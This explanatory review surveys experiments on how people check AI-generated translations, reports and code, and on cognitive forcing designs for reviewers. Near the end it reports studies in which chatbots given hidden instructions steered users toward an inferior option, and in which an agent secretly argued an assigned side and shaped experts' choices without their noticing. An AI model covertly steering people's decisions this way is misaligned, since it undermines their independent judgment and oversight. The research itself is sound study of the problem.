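Their opinions were also a poor guide to which marks worked best. Translators in *Smarter edits?* rated xTower's marks as more accurate than XCOMET's, 3.50 to 2.75 on a five-point scale. But XCOMET's marks agreed better with the changes that translators had made without help, and translators fixed the same number of planted errors with either set. Seven of the eight said that xTower's suggested wordings had helped them detect errors, and six thought the suggestions had made them faster. According to the logs, they were no faster, and they fixed two fewer planted errors with suggestions than with marks alone,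 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Still, suggestions have some advantages over marks alone. A mark on a correct phrase is a false alarm, but a suggestion there gives the translator another wording to consider. Van Tellingen and colleagues found that five translators felt more confident with suggestions, while marks alone made some of them doubt their knowledge. Translators accepted 49% of the suggestions on average, ranging from 27% to 77%, and several wanted the option to turn them off.

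### How accurate do marks have to be?

According to Van Tellingen and colleagues, early experiments gave each sentence a score or a traffic-light colour and found gains only under certain conditions, such as when the machine translation was poor. In 2021, Shenoy and colleagues tested marks on individual words in English–German translations and estimated that marking software would need an F1 score of at least 80% to be useful, which no system reached at the time.

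F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. In the English–Russian test by Popov and colleagues, the combination of three language models had an F1 of 52%, so even recent software falls well short of the 2021 target of about 80%. But that target can't be a sensible minimum for software, because the professional linguist in the same test scored only about 45%.

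F1 also weights precision and recall equally, but recall matters more for critical errors. A false alarm delays a translator by a few seconds and may be annoying, while an unmarked mistake in a dosage may reach a patient. The 80% figure came from research concerned mainly with productivity, and the newer experiments give no evidence that exceeding it would make translators faster. In QE4PE, even marks based on human consensus didn't consistently speed translators up.

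### Business reports

There are fewer experiments on ordinary prose, and most are less informative. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the one closest to normal office work. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture gave the firm's business researchers ChatGPT drafts for executive summaries of two company profiles. Participants had 70 hours to submit both summaries. They could consult any source and use as much or as little of the drafts as they liked.

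One group had plain text. A second had orange marks on statements that might be untrue and, below the draft, a blue list of things from the prompt that the draft had left out. A third had the orange marks, the blue list, and purple marks on terms that matched the prompt, Accenture's databases or public sources, to show what was probably right.

The group without marks missed 31% more errors than the groups with marks in the first task and 10% more in the second. These are relative figures, so for every 10 errors that someone with marks missed, someone without them missed about 13 in the first task and 11 in the second. The article does not give the share of errors each group caught, which would be more informative.

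The effect on omissions was much larger. Participants noticed 17% of omissions without marks and 54% with the orange marks and blue list. The blue list could show omissions, which ordinary marks can't, because it came from comparing the draft with the prompt. Such a list can cover only what the prompt mentions.

Adding purple marks made the review worse, if anything. Participants with purple marks noticed 48% of omissions, slightly fewer than those with only the orange marks and blue list. They also took 43% longer than the group without marks in the first task and 61% longer in the second. Without the purple marks, the increase in time was not statistically significant.

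As in *Smarter edits?*, people helped make the marks. The researchers told participants that the highlighting came from a hypothetical tool, but produced it with a mixture of algorithms and human work, so the results provide little evidence of how an automatic version would perform. The researchers also left some planted errors unmarked, which could have shown whether the marks drew attention away from the rest of the text, but the article doesn't report separate results for those errors. It also doesn't give the number of participants.

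Here too, people did not notice the benefit. The three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for in AI text. Interviewed by Stackpole for *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline took this as a sign of overconfidence. That may be right, but the translators' case suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people who have only worked with marks don't know how many errors they would have missed without them.

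UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* reports that Gosline has also warned that people quickly get used to such interruptions and stop noticing them. That could explain the drop from 31% to 10% between the two tasks, but the drop could equally have occurred because the errors in the second draft were easier to see. Two tasks are too few to tell.

### What readers prefer

Readers may not catch the most errors with the design they like best. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, showed 208 IBM employees AI answers next to a source text and asked them to compare ways of marking how well each part agreed with the source. Some versions coloured everything on a scale from red to green. Others coloured only the doubtful parts or added numerical scores. Each version had two forms, one with scores for whole phrases and one with scores for single terms.

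Participants most liked the version that coloured every phrase. In the first experiment, about a film star's career, they rated it 4.74 out of 7 for how easy it made checking the answer, compared with 4.29 for plain text. In the second, which used medical and workplace questions, the ratings were 5.03 and 4.81, a difference that could be due to chance. Marking every term with a number made checking seem harder, with a rating of 3.57. The second experiment had more terms to mark, and one participant complained that the numbers made the text hard to read.

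Do and colleagues asked participants to rate how checking felt, but did not measure whether they found more errors. Participants also always saw the plain version first, so they had already read the answer and its source when they rated the coloured versions. That would make checking feel easier even if the colours had no effect.

Trust is even harder to interpret. It rose from 2.63 to between 3.2 and 3.6 in the first experiment, although about half of the answer was wrong and its wording never changed. The researchers reasonably suggest that people who had already spotted the errors trusted the system more when it marked them correctly, while people who had believed the answer trusted it less. But they found this pattern by splitting participants according to their first ratings, and only 17 of the 104 were in the believing group. Very low and very high ratings also tend to move toward the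 average the second time, even without marking, because some of the first ratings were due to chance.

The colours were also unusually reliable, because the researchers had written the errors into the answers and set the colours by hand or by comparison with a correct version. With ordinary software, some errors would appear in green. Zhang and colleagues recommend that interfaces avoid any visual convention implying that someone has verified the unmarked text, and green shading implies almost explicitly that the text is right.

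Some evidence suggests that highlighting the support for an answer makes people more likely to accept it. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers to maths and reading questions were correct, with up to two minutes for each. Some saw answers with highlights that linked the reasoning to supporting facts in the question. They took nearly 25% less time, but the highlights tended to make them believe an answer was accurate, whether it was right or wrong. Together with the extra time that purple marks added at Accenture, this is a reason to mark only what looks doubtful, even if readers would rather see everything in colour.

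Another option is to treat all passages the same instead of marking some of them. The software in *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) prompts the reader to check the answer line by line, without giving verdicts. In a test with 16 people, this made them significantly better at filtering out distorted claims. It also took more time and mental effort than a version in which an AI told them what was wrong.

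## What helps people review AI-written code?

In code review, a programmer proposes a change to a shared program (a pull request), and at least one colleague examines it before it goes in. The reviewer sees a list of changed files, with added lines in green and deleted lines in red. They comment on particular lines, then approve the change or ask for revisions. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to 1976, when Fagan introduced formal inspections, in which a small team with fixed roles went through the code in a meeting. Later research found that people noticed most defects while preparing alone beforehand, and teams gradually gave up the meetings.

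Unlike a letter to a patient, code can be partly checked by a machine. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Most projects run their tests automatically on every pull request, so reviewers often know the code works on those inputs. They still have to judge whether it works on other inputs and whether it solves the right problem.

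Code is also harder to read in order than prose. A change may span a dozen files, and a line that looks fine in one may be wrong because of a line in another. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), reviewers with more working memory were better at finding these scattered defects, and large, complex changes made reviewers perform worse.

### More changes than people can read

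AI has made code changes much easier to write, but people still have to review them. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed 24 others. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. In an older study, the average was a little over six hours, so reviewers may now be spreading similar hours over many more changes.

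Of the developers who compared their reviews with those before AI, 71% agreed that they now focus more on high-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some of this shift is sensible, because AI tools can fix small faults first. But interviewees also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and developers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up. Only about 9% of those invited took part, so the survey may not represent the whole company.

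It is harder to establish how often people approve AI changes without reading them, because platforms record approvals but not whether anyone read the code. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) found that only 43% of 939,011 accepted pull requests from 182 open-source projects had a reviewer. That figure doesn't separate AI-written changes from others. It also doesn't show whether programmers read their AI-written code before submitting it, because the logs don't record that.

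### Marks on code that people are likely to edit

Marking parts of the code might show reviewers where to look when they can't read everything closely. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, 2024) tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer corrected three short Python programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. One program had no marks, one had marks on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one had marks on tokens that people were likely to edit. The programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run a set of tests at any time.

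To predict the edits, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same programs, with six people working on each. They marked every token that at least four of the six had changed. They then set the probability threshold so that both kinds of mark covered about the same amount of text.

| Result | No marks | Low-probability marks | Predicted-edit marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
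| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of marks, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Programmers who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Programmers were clearly faster with predicted-edit marks than with low-probability marks, and rated them more useful. They were also faster with predicted-edit marks than with no marks, but that difference was borderline, although the ten-minute limit probably hid some of it. They added less code with predicted-edit marks than with no marks. The differences in tests passed and in rankings could be due to chance. Many people seemed to rank the tools by the quality of the code, which varied from task to task, instead of by the marks. One described a tool as having "reasonable code and bad highlights".

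The two kinds of mark differed because low probability is as weak a sign of error in code as it is in prose. Low-probability marks tended to fall on new variable names, comparison signs and words that open a function or loop, most of which were correct. But some obvious errors had high probabilities. Codex wrote one program largely in the syntax of Ruby, another programming language, and closed its blocks with "end", which Python does not use for this. After several lines of Ruby, "end" was very likely to come next, so it got no low-probability mark. It did get a predicted-edit mark, because programmers had to remove it to make the code run.

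The programmers' edits fit this explanation. They changed 47% of the tokens in the predicted-edit set without any marks and 65% with the marks. In the low-probability set, they changed 23% without marks and 26% with them. So people largely ignored marks that didn't point to a plausible problem.

The edit rates give no sign that the predicted-edit marks drew attention away from the rest of the code. With the marks, people changed 13% of unmarked tokens. Without them, people changed 21% of all tokens, but that includes the faulty tokens that would have been marked. The published percentages imply that the marks covered about 23% of tokens, and leaving those out brings the rate without marks down to about 13% too. Fewer edits would have been a warning sign, as they were for the Dutch translators in QE4PE.

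In one task, both the marks and the tests failed to reveal missing code. Codex's program for converting numbers to base 7 added a stray zero to every answer. The only predicted-edit mark was on that zero, and deleting the zero made the program pass every test the researchers had supplied. However, the program still failed on one unusual input because Codex had left out the code to handle it. Three of nine programmers with predicted-edit marks submitted this incomplete fix, as did three of ten with low-probability marks and two of eleven without marks. These numbers are too small to show that the marks contributed to the mistake, and the marks could not have highlighted code that wasn't there.

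These results are close to a best case for predicted-edit marks, because the predictions were based on people's corrections to the same programs. A general model would have to learn from edits to other code. The programs were also short, job-interview-style exercises, and Codex is an old model whose mistakes may differ from those of current models. Still, the distinction between what a model might have written differently and what a person would need to change doesn't depend on Codex.

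### When AI comments come before reading

Besides marking code, an AI reviewer can describe the problems it finds. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. The developers completed 72 reviews, either without help, starting from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), or starting from comments that correctly described every planted problem. The researchers wrote these comments but said they came from an AI.

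| Result | No comments | ChatGPT's comments | Complete comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines discussed by the whole group | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

ChatGPT's comments made the reviews longer but did not help people find more of the planted problems. Two outside developers rated the planted problems as the most serious, at 2.2 out of 3 on average, while ChatGPT's additional points averaged 1.6. Even the planted problems were only relatively serious, since most made the code harder to maintain but did not make it give wrong results. The experiment was small enough to miss a fairly large effect. The published regression is consistent with ChatGPT's comments roughly doubling or halving the odds of reporting a planted problem.

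The reviewers who were given ChatGPT's comments seem to have looked mainly at the places it had commented on. ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who used them reached 50%. If they kept everything ChatGPT had found, they found only about 14% of the problems it had missed, while people working alone found 50% of all the problems. The developers with ChatGPT's reviews also discussed fewer different lines as a group, which suggests that the comments drew their attention to the same places.

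Another possible explanation for the 14% is that ChatGPT had found the easy problems and left the hard ones, but people and ChatGPT seem to notice quite different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared 447 human comments on real pull requests with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human comments, and about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. If the same was true of the planted problems, a reviewer who read the code as carefully as before and added ChatGPT's findings should have reported well over half of them.

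An earlier experiment suggests that comments don't have to narrow reviewers' attention. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes how Spadini and colleagues showed reviewers a comment about one bug to see whether they would overlook other kinds of bugs. They did not, and the comment reminded them of a kind of bug that developers don't usually look for. Perhaps reviewers treat a single comment as a hint but see a full review as finished work.

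GPT-4's performance is out of date, so the condition with complete comments may be a better guide to current tools. Developers kept nearly all of those comments and therefore reported nearly all the planted problems. If an AI found 80% of the problems, and reviewers kept all its correct comments and found 14% of the rest, they would report about 83% in total, compared with the 50% they found alone. But people who learn to expect nearly complete comments may stop looking for problems the AI missed, and an experiment with three reviews per person can't show whether they would.

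Even complete comments did not save time. Reviewers had to read each one, understand it and check it against the code, and on average they took longer than people without comments, though the difference could be due to chance. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a similar result from industry logs. In a study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close pull requests, though the changes themselves may have been harder.

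Developers may still like having the comments first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that showed an AI review upfront to one that answered questions on request, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues instead recommend showing the AI's comments only after reviewers have finished their own inspection.

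More explanation may increase trust without increasing agreement. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people with varied programming backgrounds real code changes with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject them. Some recommendations came with review comments, and some also had explanations next to the relevant lines. People trusted the version with both comments and explanations most (4.0 out of 5), but they agreed with the AI most often when they saw only the comments (89% of the time). The researchers suggest that detailed explanations may prompt people to question the recommendation. These figures don't show that anyone made better decisions, because agreement is only desirable when the AI is right.

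### The order of the files

Reviewers neglect parts of a change even when there are no AI comments. Most of the experiments on this used code written by people, but they are still useful because they measure how people read, which has probably changed less than the models have.

Review platforms usually list files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues analysed comments in 138 open-source Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines. To test whether people also missed more bugs there, they gave 106 participants, mostly software developers, a change to review with five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants.

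One bug denied a discount to some eligible customers. When it was in the first file, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), and when it was in the last, 18 of 50 did (36%). The other bug overcharged some customers for shipping. When it was in the first file, 26 of 50 people found it (52%), and when it was in the last, 24 of 56 did (43%), a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had one bug in each position. Across both groups, 34 people found only the bug in the first file and 16 found only the bug in the last, which would be unlikely if position made no difference.

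Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters said a bug's position had not affected whether they found it. Like the translators who thought marks had made no difference, they could not know what they would have found under other conditions.

The effect looks much smaller in project histories. Rahman and colleagues checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix, which might mean that the earlier review had missed something. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The measure is crude, since it identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' notes, and more than half of all files met the definition. Only very large changes have a thirtieth file, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of position from that of size. The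 experiment is therefore better evidence that position matters, but it measured the gap on two planted bugs, so the size of that gap may not be typical.

Changing the order of the files can shift reviewers' attention to those that need it more, though it doesn't increase their total attention. Showing the riskiest files first seems sensible if someone can identify them. Two reviewers could also read the files in opposite orders, so that the same file doesn't come last for both. These suggestions are inferences from the experiment, which tested neither.

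### Checklists, smaller changes and tests

A simple instruction can help more than a checklist. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, most of them experienced developers, a code change with two planted security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption method. Some participants received no special instructions, while the rest learned that the researchers were interested in security. Of the groups that knew this, one also received a standard checklist and another received a short one tailored to the code and its flaws.

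Braz and colleagues report that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect the flaws. Figures like this usually refer to odds, in which case a reviewer with a 20% chance of finding a flaw would have a 67% chance after the instruction. Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement, even though the tailored one covered exactly the right problems. This suggests that the reviewers already knew how to recognise the flaws but had not been looking for them.

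The same approach could work for AI-written code if reviewers know what kind of error to expect. But someone searching for security flaws could pay less attention to everything else. Checklists may still be worthwhile in other settings. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) concludes that they help with complex reviews but can make people perform worse on simple ones.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) tested the common advice to split a large change into smaller ones. The 28 participants, a mixture of professionals and graduate students, reported fewer false problems when the researchers had split the change into coherent parts, but they found about the same number of defects as when it was left whole. Fewer false reports save the code's author time. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain in defects found.

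The log data on size are harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a change reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. But their measure of missed bugs was lowest, at 35%, for changes with about ten files, and near 60% both for changes with two or three files and for those with more than 20. The researchers suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Such a sharp dip could also come from the way they identified bugs, so it is weak grounds for telling programmers to aim for ten files.

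Reading the tests before the code helps less. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* describes a controlled experiment in which people who started with the tests found more defects in the tests but the same proportion of defects in the code. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that this order did not significantly affect the overall number or quality of review comments. Better tests could still be valuable when an AI writes both the code and its tests. If it misunderstands the task, it may write tests that expect the wrong answer, and the faulty code will pass them.

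### Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code

Labelling AI code might make people more careful, but it can also change their decisions without improving them. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes and let them choose again. Most ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix.

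*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment on how people read code labelled as AI-generated. In the experiment, 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without it.

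Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, in a fairly complex passage of 25 lines, but it made little difference in very short passages. Their eyes still moved in steps of about the same length with and without the label. Shorter steps usually mean closer reading, so the researchers concluded that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly, although several had said that they checked it more thoroughly.

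The extra time may have helped reviewers find bugs, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more of them. The label also highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and these features may have added more of the extra time than the mention of AI did. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as an explanation of the code, while others looked back and forth between the two to check whether the code matched the prompt.

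That second use could help people catch code that runs but does the wrong thing, which tests and marks often miss. The experiment can't show whether it did, because the researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure how many of those faults people caught.

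## Should reviewers form their own view before they see the draft?

Tufano and colleagues wanted programmers to finish their own inspection before seeing an AI's comments. Judgment-first review applies the same order to a whole draft. In the best-known experiment, designs of this kind helped people reject wrong advice but didn't improve their results overall. They are also hard to use on long drafts, because reviewers can't form a complete view without doing the drafter's work themselves.

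### Four ways to hold back a draft

In the strictest form, a doctor writes a full reply to the patient before opening the AI's draft, then compares the two. In a quicker form, the doctor first records only a brief verdict, such as "needs to be seen today" or "can wait". A third form shows the patient's message at once but delays the draft by, say, 30 seconds, and a fourth hides the draft until the doctor clicks a button. The delay and the button give the doctor a chance to think first, but they don't ensure it because neither requires the doctor to record a view.

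All four are kinds of cognitive forcing, meaning designs that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think before deciding. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where examples include checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. They argue that people mostly decide by habit and rules of thumb because careful reasoning takes effort. Someone who has found an AI reliable may start accepting its suggestions as a rule, without examining each one.

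Forming a view before seeing the draft should help reviewers in two ways. First, it keeps the draft from anchoring their initial judgment, though the draft can still change it. A doctor who reads about a 32-year-old with nausea and thinks of pregnancy will still have that thought when the draft's advice on diet appears. Second, it helps reviewers notice where they disagree with the draft. A reviewer who has written "possible ketoacidosis" and then reads about stomach viruses can see the conflict and knows which part of the draft to check.

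Unlike a delay or a button, a record of both the first and the final answer also lets an organisation count how often people give up a correct view. In the study of tumour-cell estimates, such records showed that AI advice had overturned some correct judgments.

An early view can only protect what the reviewer would have got right alone. Suppose that, in cases where the AI is wrong, a share p of reviewers would reach the right answer unaided, and a share s of those give it up after seeing the draft. The share who end up right is then

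p(1 − s)

plus any who notice the error only on reading the draft. If p is 50% and s is 40%, that is 30%. A reviewer who doesn't know the current vaccination guidance gains nothing from writing down an outdated answer first.

### Carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these designs with photographs of meals. Participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a replacement low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and ranked four replacements, explaining how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

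The experiment compared six conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's suggestion and explanation, shown at once
- the same, with the AI's confidence added whenever it was unsure
- the suggestion on request
- the participant's own answer first, followed by the suggestion and a chance to revise
- a 30-second wait before the suggestion

Participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each. The researchers analysed 199 people after removing 49 who repeatedly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate. Removing them was reasonable, but it means the results describe people who were making at least some effort, and those removed may resemble reviewers who approve drafts without reading them.

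For the main analysis, the researchers pooled the two designs that showed the suggestion at once, and likewise the three forcing designs.

| Result | No AI | Shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
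| Right ingredient and replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole answer when it was wrong | – | 30% | 26% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points. Overreliance on the whole answer fell less, from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance, although significantly more people got the whole answer right. Even with the forcing designs, people did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Bad advice lowered their accuracy in choosing the ingredient by 41 points, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points.

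The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a recorded answer works better than a wait or a button. If the people who answered first started near the 49% for people without AI and ended near the pooled 27%, they gave up about 45% of their correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong one.

Forcing also failed to raise accuracy across all the meals, seemingly because people resisted good advice a little more as well as bad. Based on the table, the AI was wrong on 25 out of 100 meals, and people with a forcing design chose the right ingredient on about seven of those, compared with two without one. On the other 75, they were right about 50 times instead of 54.

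This trade-off gets worse as the AI improves. At those rates, people would choose equally well with or without forcing if the AI were right about 79% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would choose correctly on about 65% of meals with forcing and 69% without it. These figures are only a rough guide, because the loss on correct advice may be due to chance. They also count every mistake equally, which is reasonable for meal choices but not for medical mistakes as serious as missing a case of ketoacidosis.

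### Who benefits, and who likes it

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system averaged 3.78 with immediate suggestions and 3.62 with forcing designs, and trust averaged 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64), but no more difficult to work with.

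The stronger evidence is a set of correlations. When the AI was wrong, people did better with designs they trusted less, liked less and found harder. Doing better may partly explain the lower trust, since people who catch an AI making mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

The researchers also tested whether forcing helps some people more than others. They used four questions to measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, both halves got better at finding the right ingredient, with high scorers rising from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. High scorers also got the whole answer right more often, rising from 2% to 11%, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

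So the extra benefit for people who enjoy thinking appears mainly in the harder, two-part answer. Even there the evidence is limited, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The groups differed more clearly in their ratings. High scorers trusted the forcing designs less than the immediate ones (3.56 against 3.89) and were less willing to use them, whereas low scorers rated both about the same. The reviewers who benefit most from such a feature may therefore be the first to turn it off if they can.

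Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment (sample of 373) in which people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This fits Buçinca's division between people with a low and a high need, but it limits the main finding, because the task was a serious professional judgement.

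Stating a view first is also weak protection against an adviser that promotes the wrong option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in a financial or emotional decision, consulted an AI and then rated the options again. Some of the AIs had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. Those AIs shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, and at least three quarters of their users called them helpful. Everyone gave a rating first, so we don't know whether people would have moved further without doing so.

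### More time and flipped predictions

A delay should work only if people use the time to think. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) varied thinking time directly in two experiments, and *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) discusses both.

In the first, Mechanical Turk workers used data about students to predict who would pass a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples that matched that figure. They then reversed eight of the AI's predictions in the 36 test cases, which lowered its accuracy there to 58%. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case.

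Workers given 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed predictions. Collins notes that this result is barely statistically significant and that the researchers didn't preregister their analysis or report overall accuracy. Workers with more time may simply have disagreed with all predictions more often.

The second experiment is relevant to that worry. The researchers trained the AI without three useful facts that the workers could see, including how long each student studied, so that the workers had something to add. Workers without AI had 25 seconds for each case, and one group with AI always had 18. Other groups with AI had 10 or 25 seconds, set either at random or by the AI's confidence, with 25 seconds when its confidence was low. A last group also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

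When the AI was wrong, workers without AI did better than every group that had it, which the researchers took as evidence of anchoring bias. But when the AI was right, every group with AI did much better than workers without it. Collins points out that every condition that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones. Overall performance was about the same in all conditions, much as in the meal experiment.

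Collins objects to calling this a bias. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%. The wheel had nothing to do with the answer, so letting it affect their guesses was a mistake. But an AI's prediction is relevant evidence, and these workers had been given good reason to think it was accurate.

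A short calculation supports the objection. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time alone, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree on a pass-or-fail question, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

(0.85 × 0.40) / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60) = 79%

The worker should then usually defer to the AI. With the AI's true accuracy of 58%, the figure drops to 48%, and deferring is no better than tossing a coin. Workers behave the same way in both cases, and the main fault is in what the researchers told them.

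I think Collins is right about these experiments, but the objection applies less well to most reviews of drafts. The workers had a few seconds and nothing to consult, so when they disagreed with the AI they could only choose a side. A doctor who disagrees with a draft can reread the patient's message or look up the guidance. Forming an early view is useful because it shows the reviewer what is worth checking, and they can still decide in the AI's favour afterwards. So a review tool should make it easy for reviewers to examine the evidence where they disagree with the draft, rather than just asking them to choose between their answer and the AI's.

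### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In a long piece of work, an AI can influence the result well before there is a finished draft to review. People often assume that experts who hand work to an agent, an AI that carries out tasks itself, still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial of that assumption. The AI company Anthropic published the paper in October 2026 with a summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*.

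Fifty people with experience in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with the agent Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme raised farms' productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4%. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the choices the analysts faced along the way:

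- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes over time between farms in the programme and other farms, or compare their levels directly with statistical adjustments
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the full membership
- whether to count each farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

Experts could defend either option in each case. For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. The agent's hidden instructions were to make an honest case for its side, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

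The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, because the coin would match whatever they preferred about half the time. If the agent settles a share f of the choices, and the coin matches the analyst's own preference in half of the rest, then

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86

which gives f = 72%. That agrees with the trial's direct estimate, which compared how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it and when it favoured the alternative.

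The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) that 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured extending it, and 36% when the agent opposed it. The difference was not statistically significant. But Herdağdelen and colleagues found that they could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis, which they did not plan in advance, suggests that an agent can sway a conclusion through the steps that lead to it.

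When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of its influence, because the questions asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and someone persuaded by an argument would naturally give it without saying where they heard it. But a manager who read those explanations would have little idea how much the agent had contributed.

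It also isn't evidence that the analysts made mistakes. Both options were defensible, so an analyst with no strong preference could reasonably accept a good argument for one of them from an agent or a colleague. The trial had no human adviser for comparison. The finding does undermine the idea that an expert's signature shows independent judgment. As KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out, a review that looks only for errors won't detect this influence, because there is no error to find.

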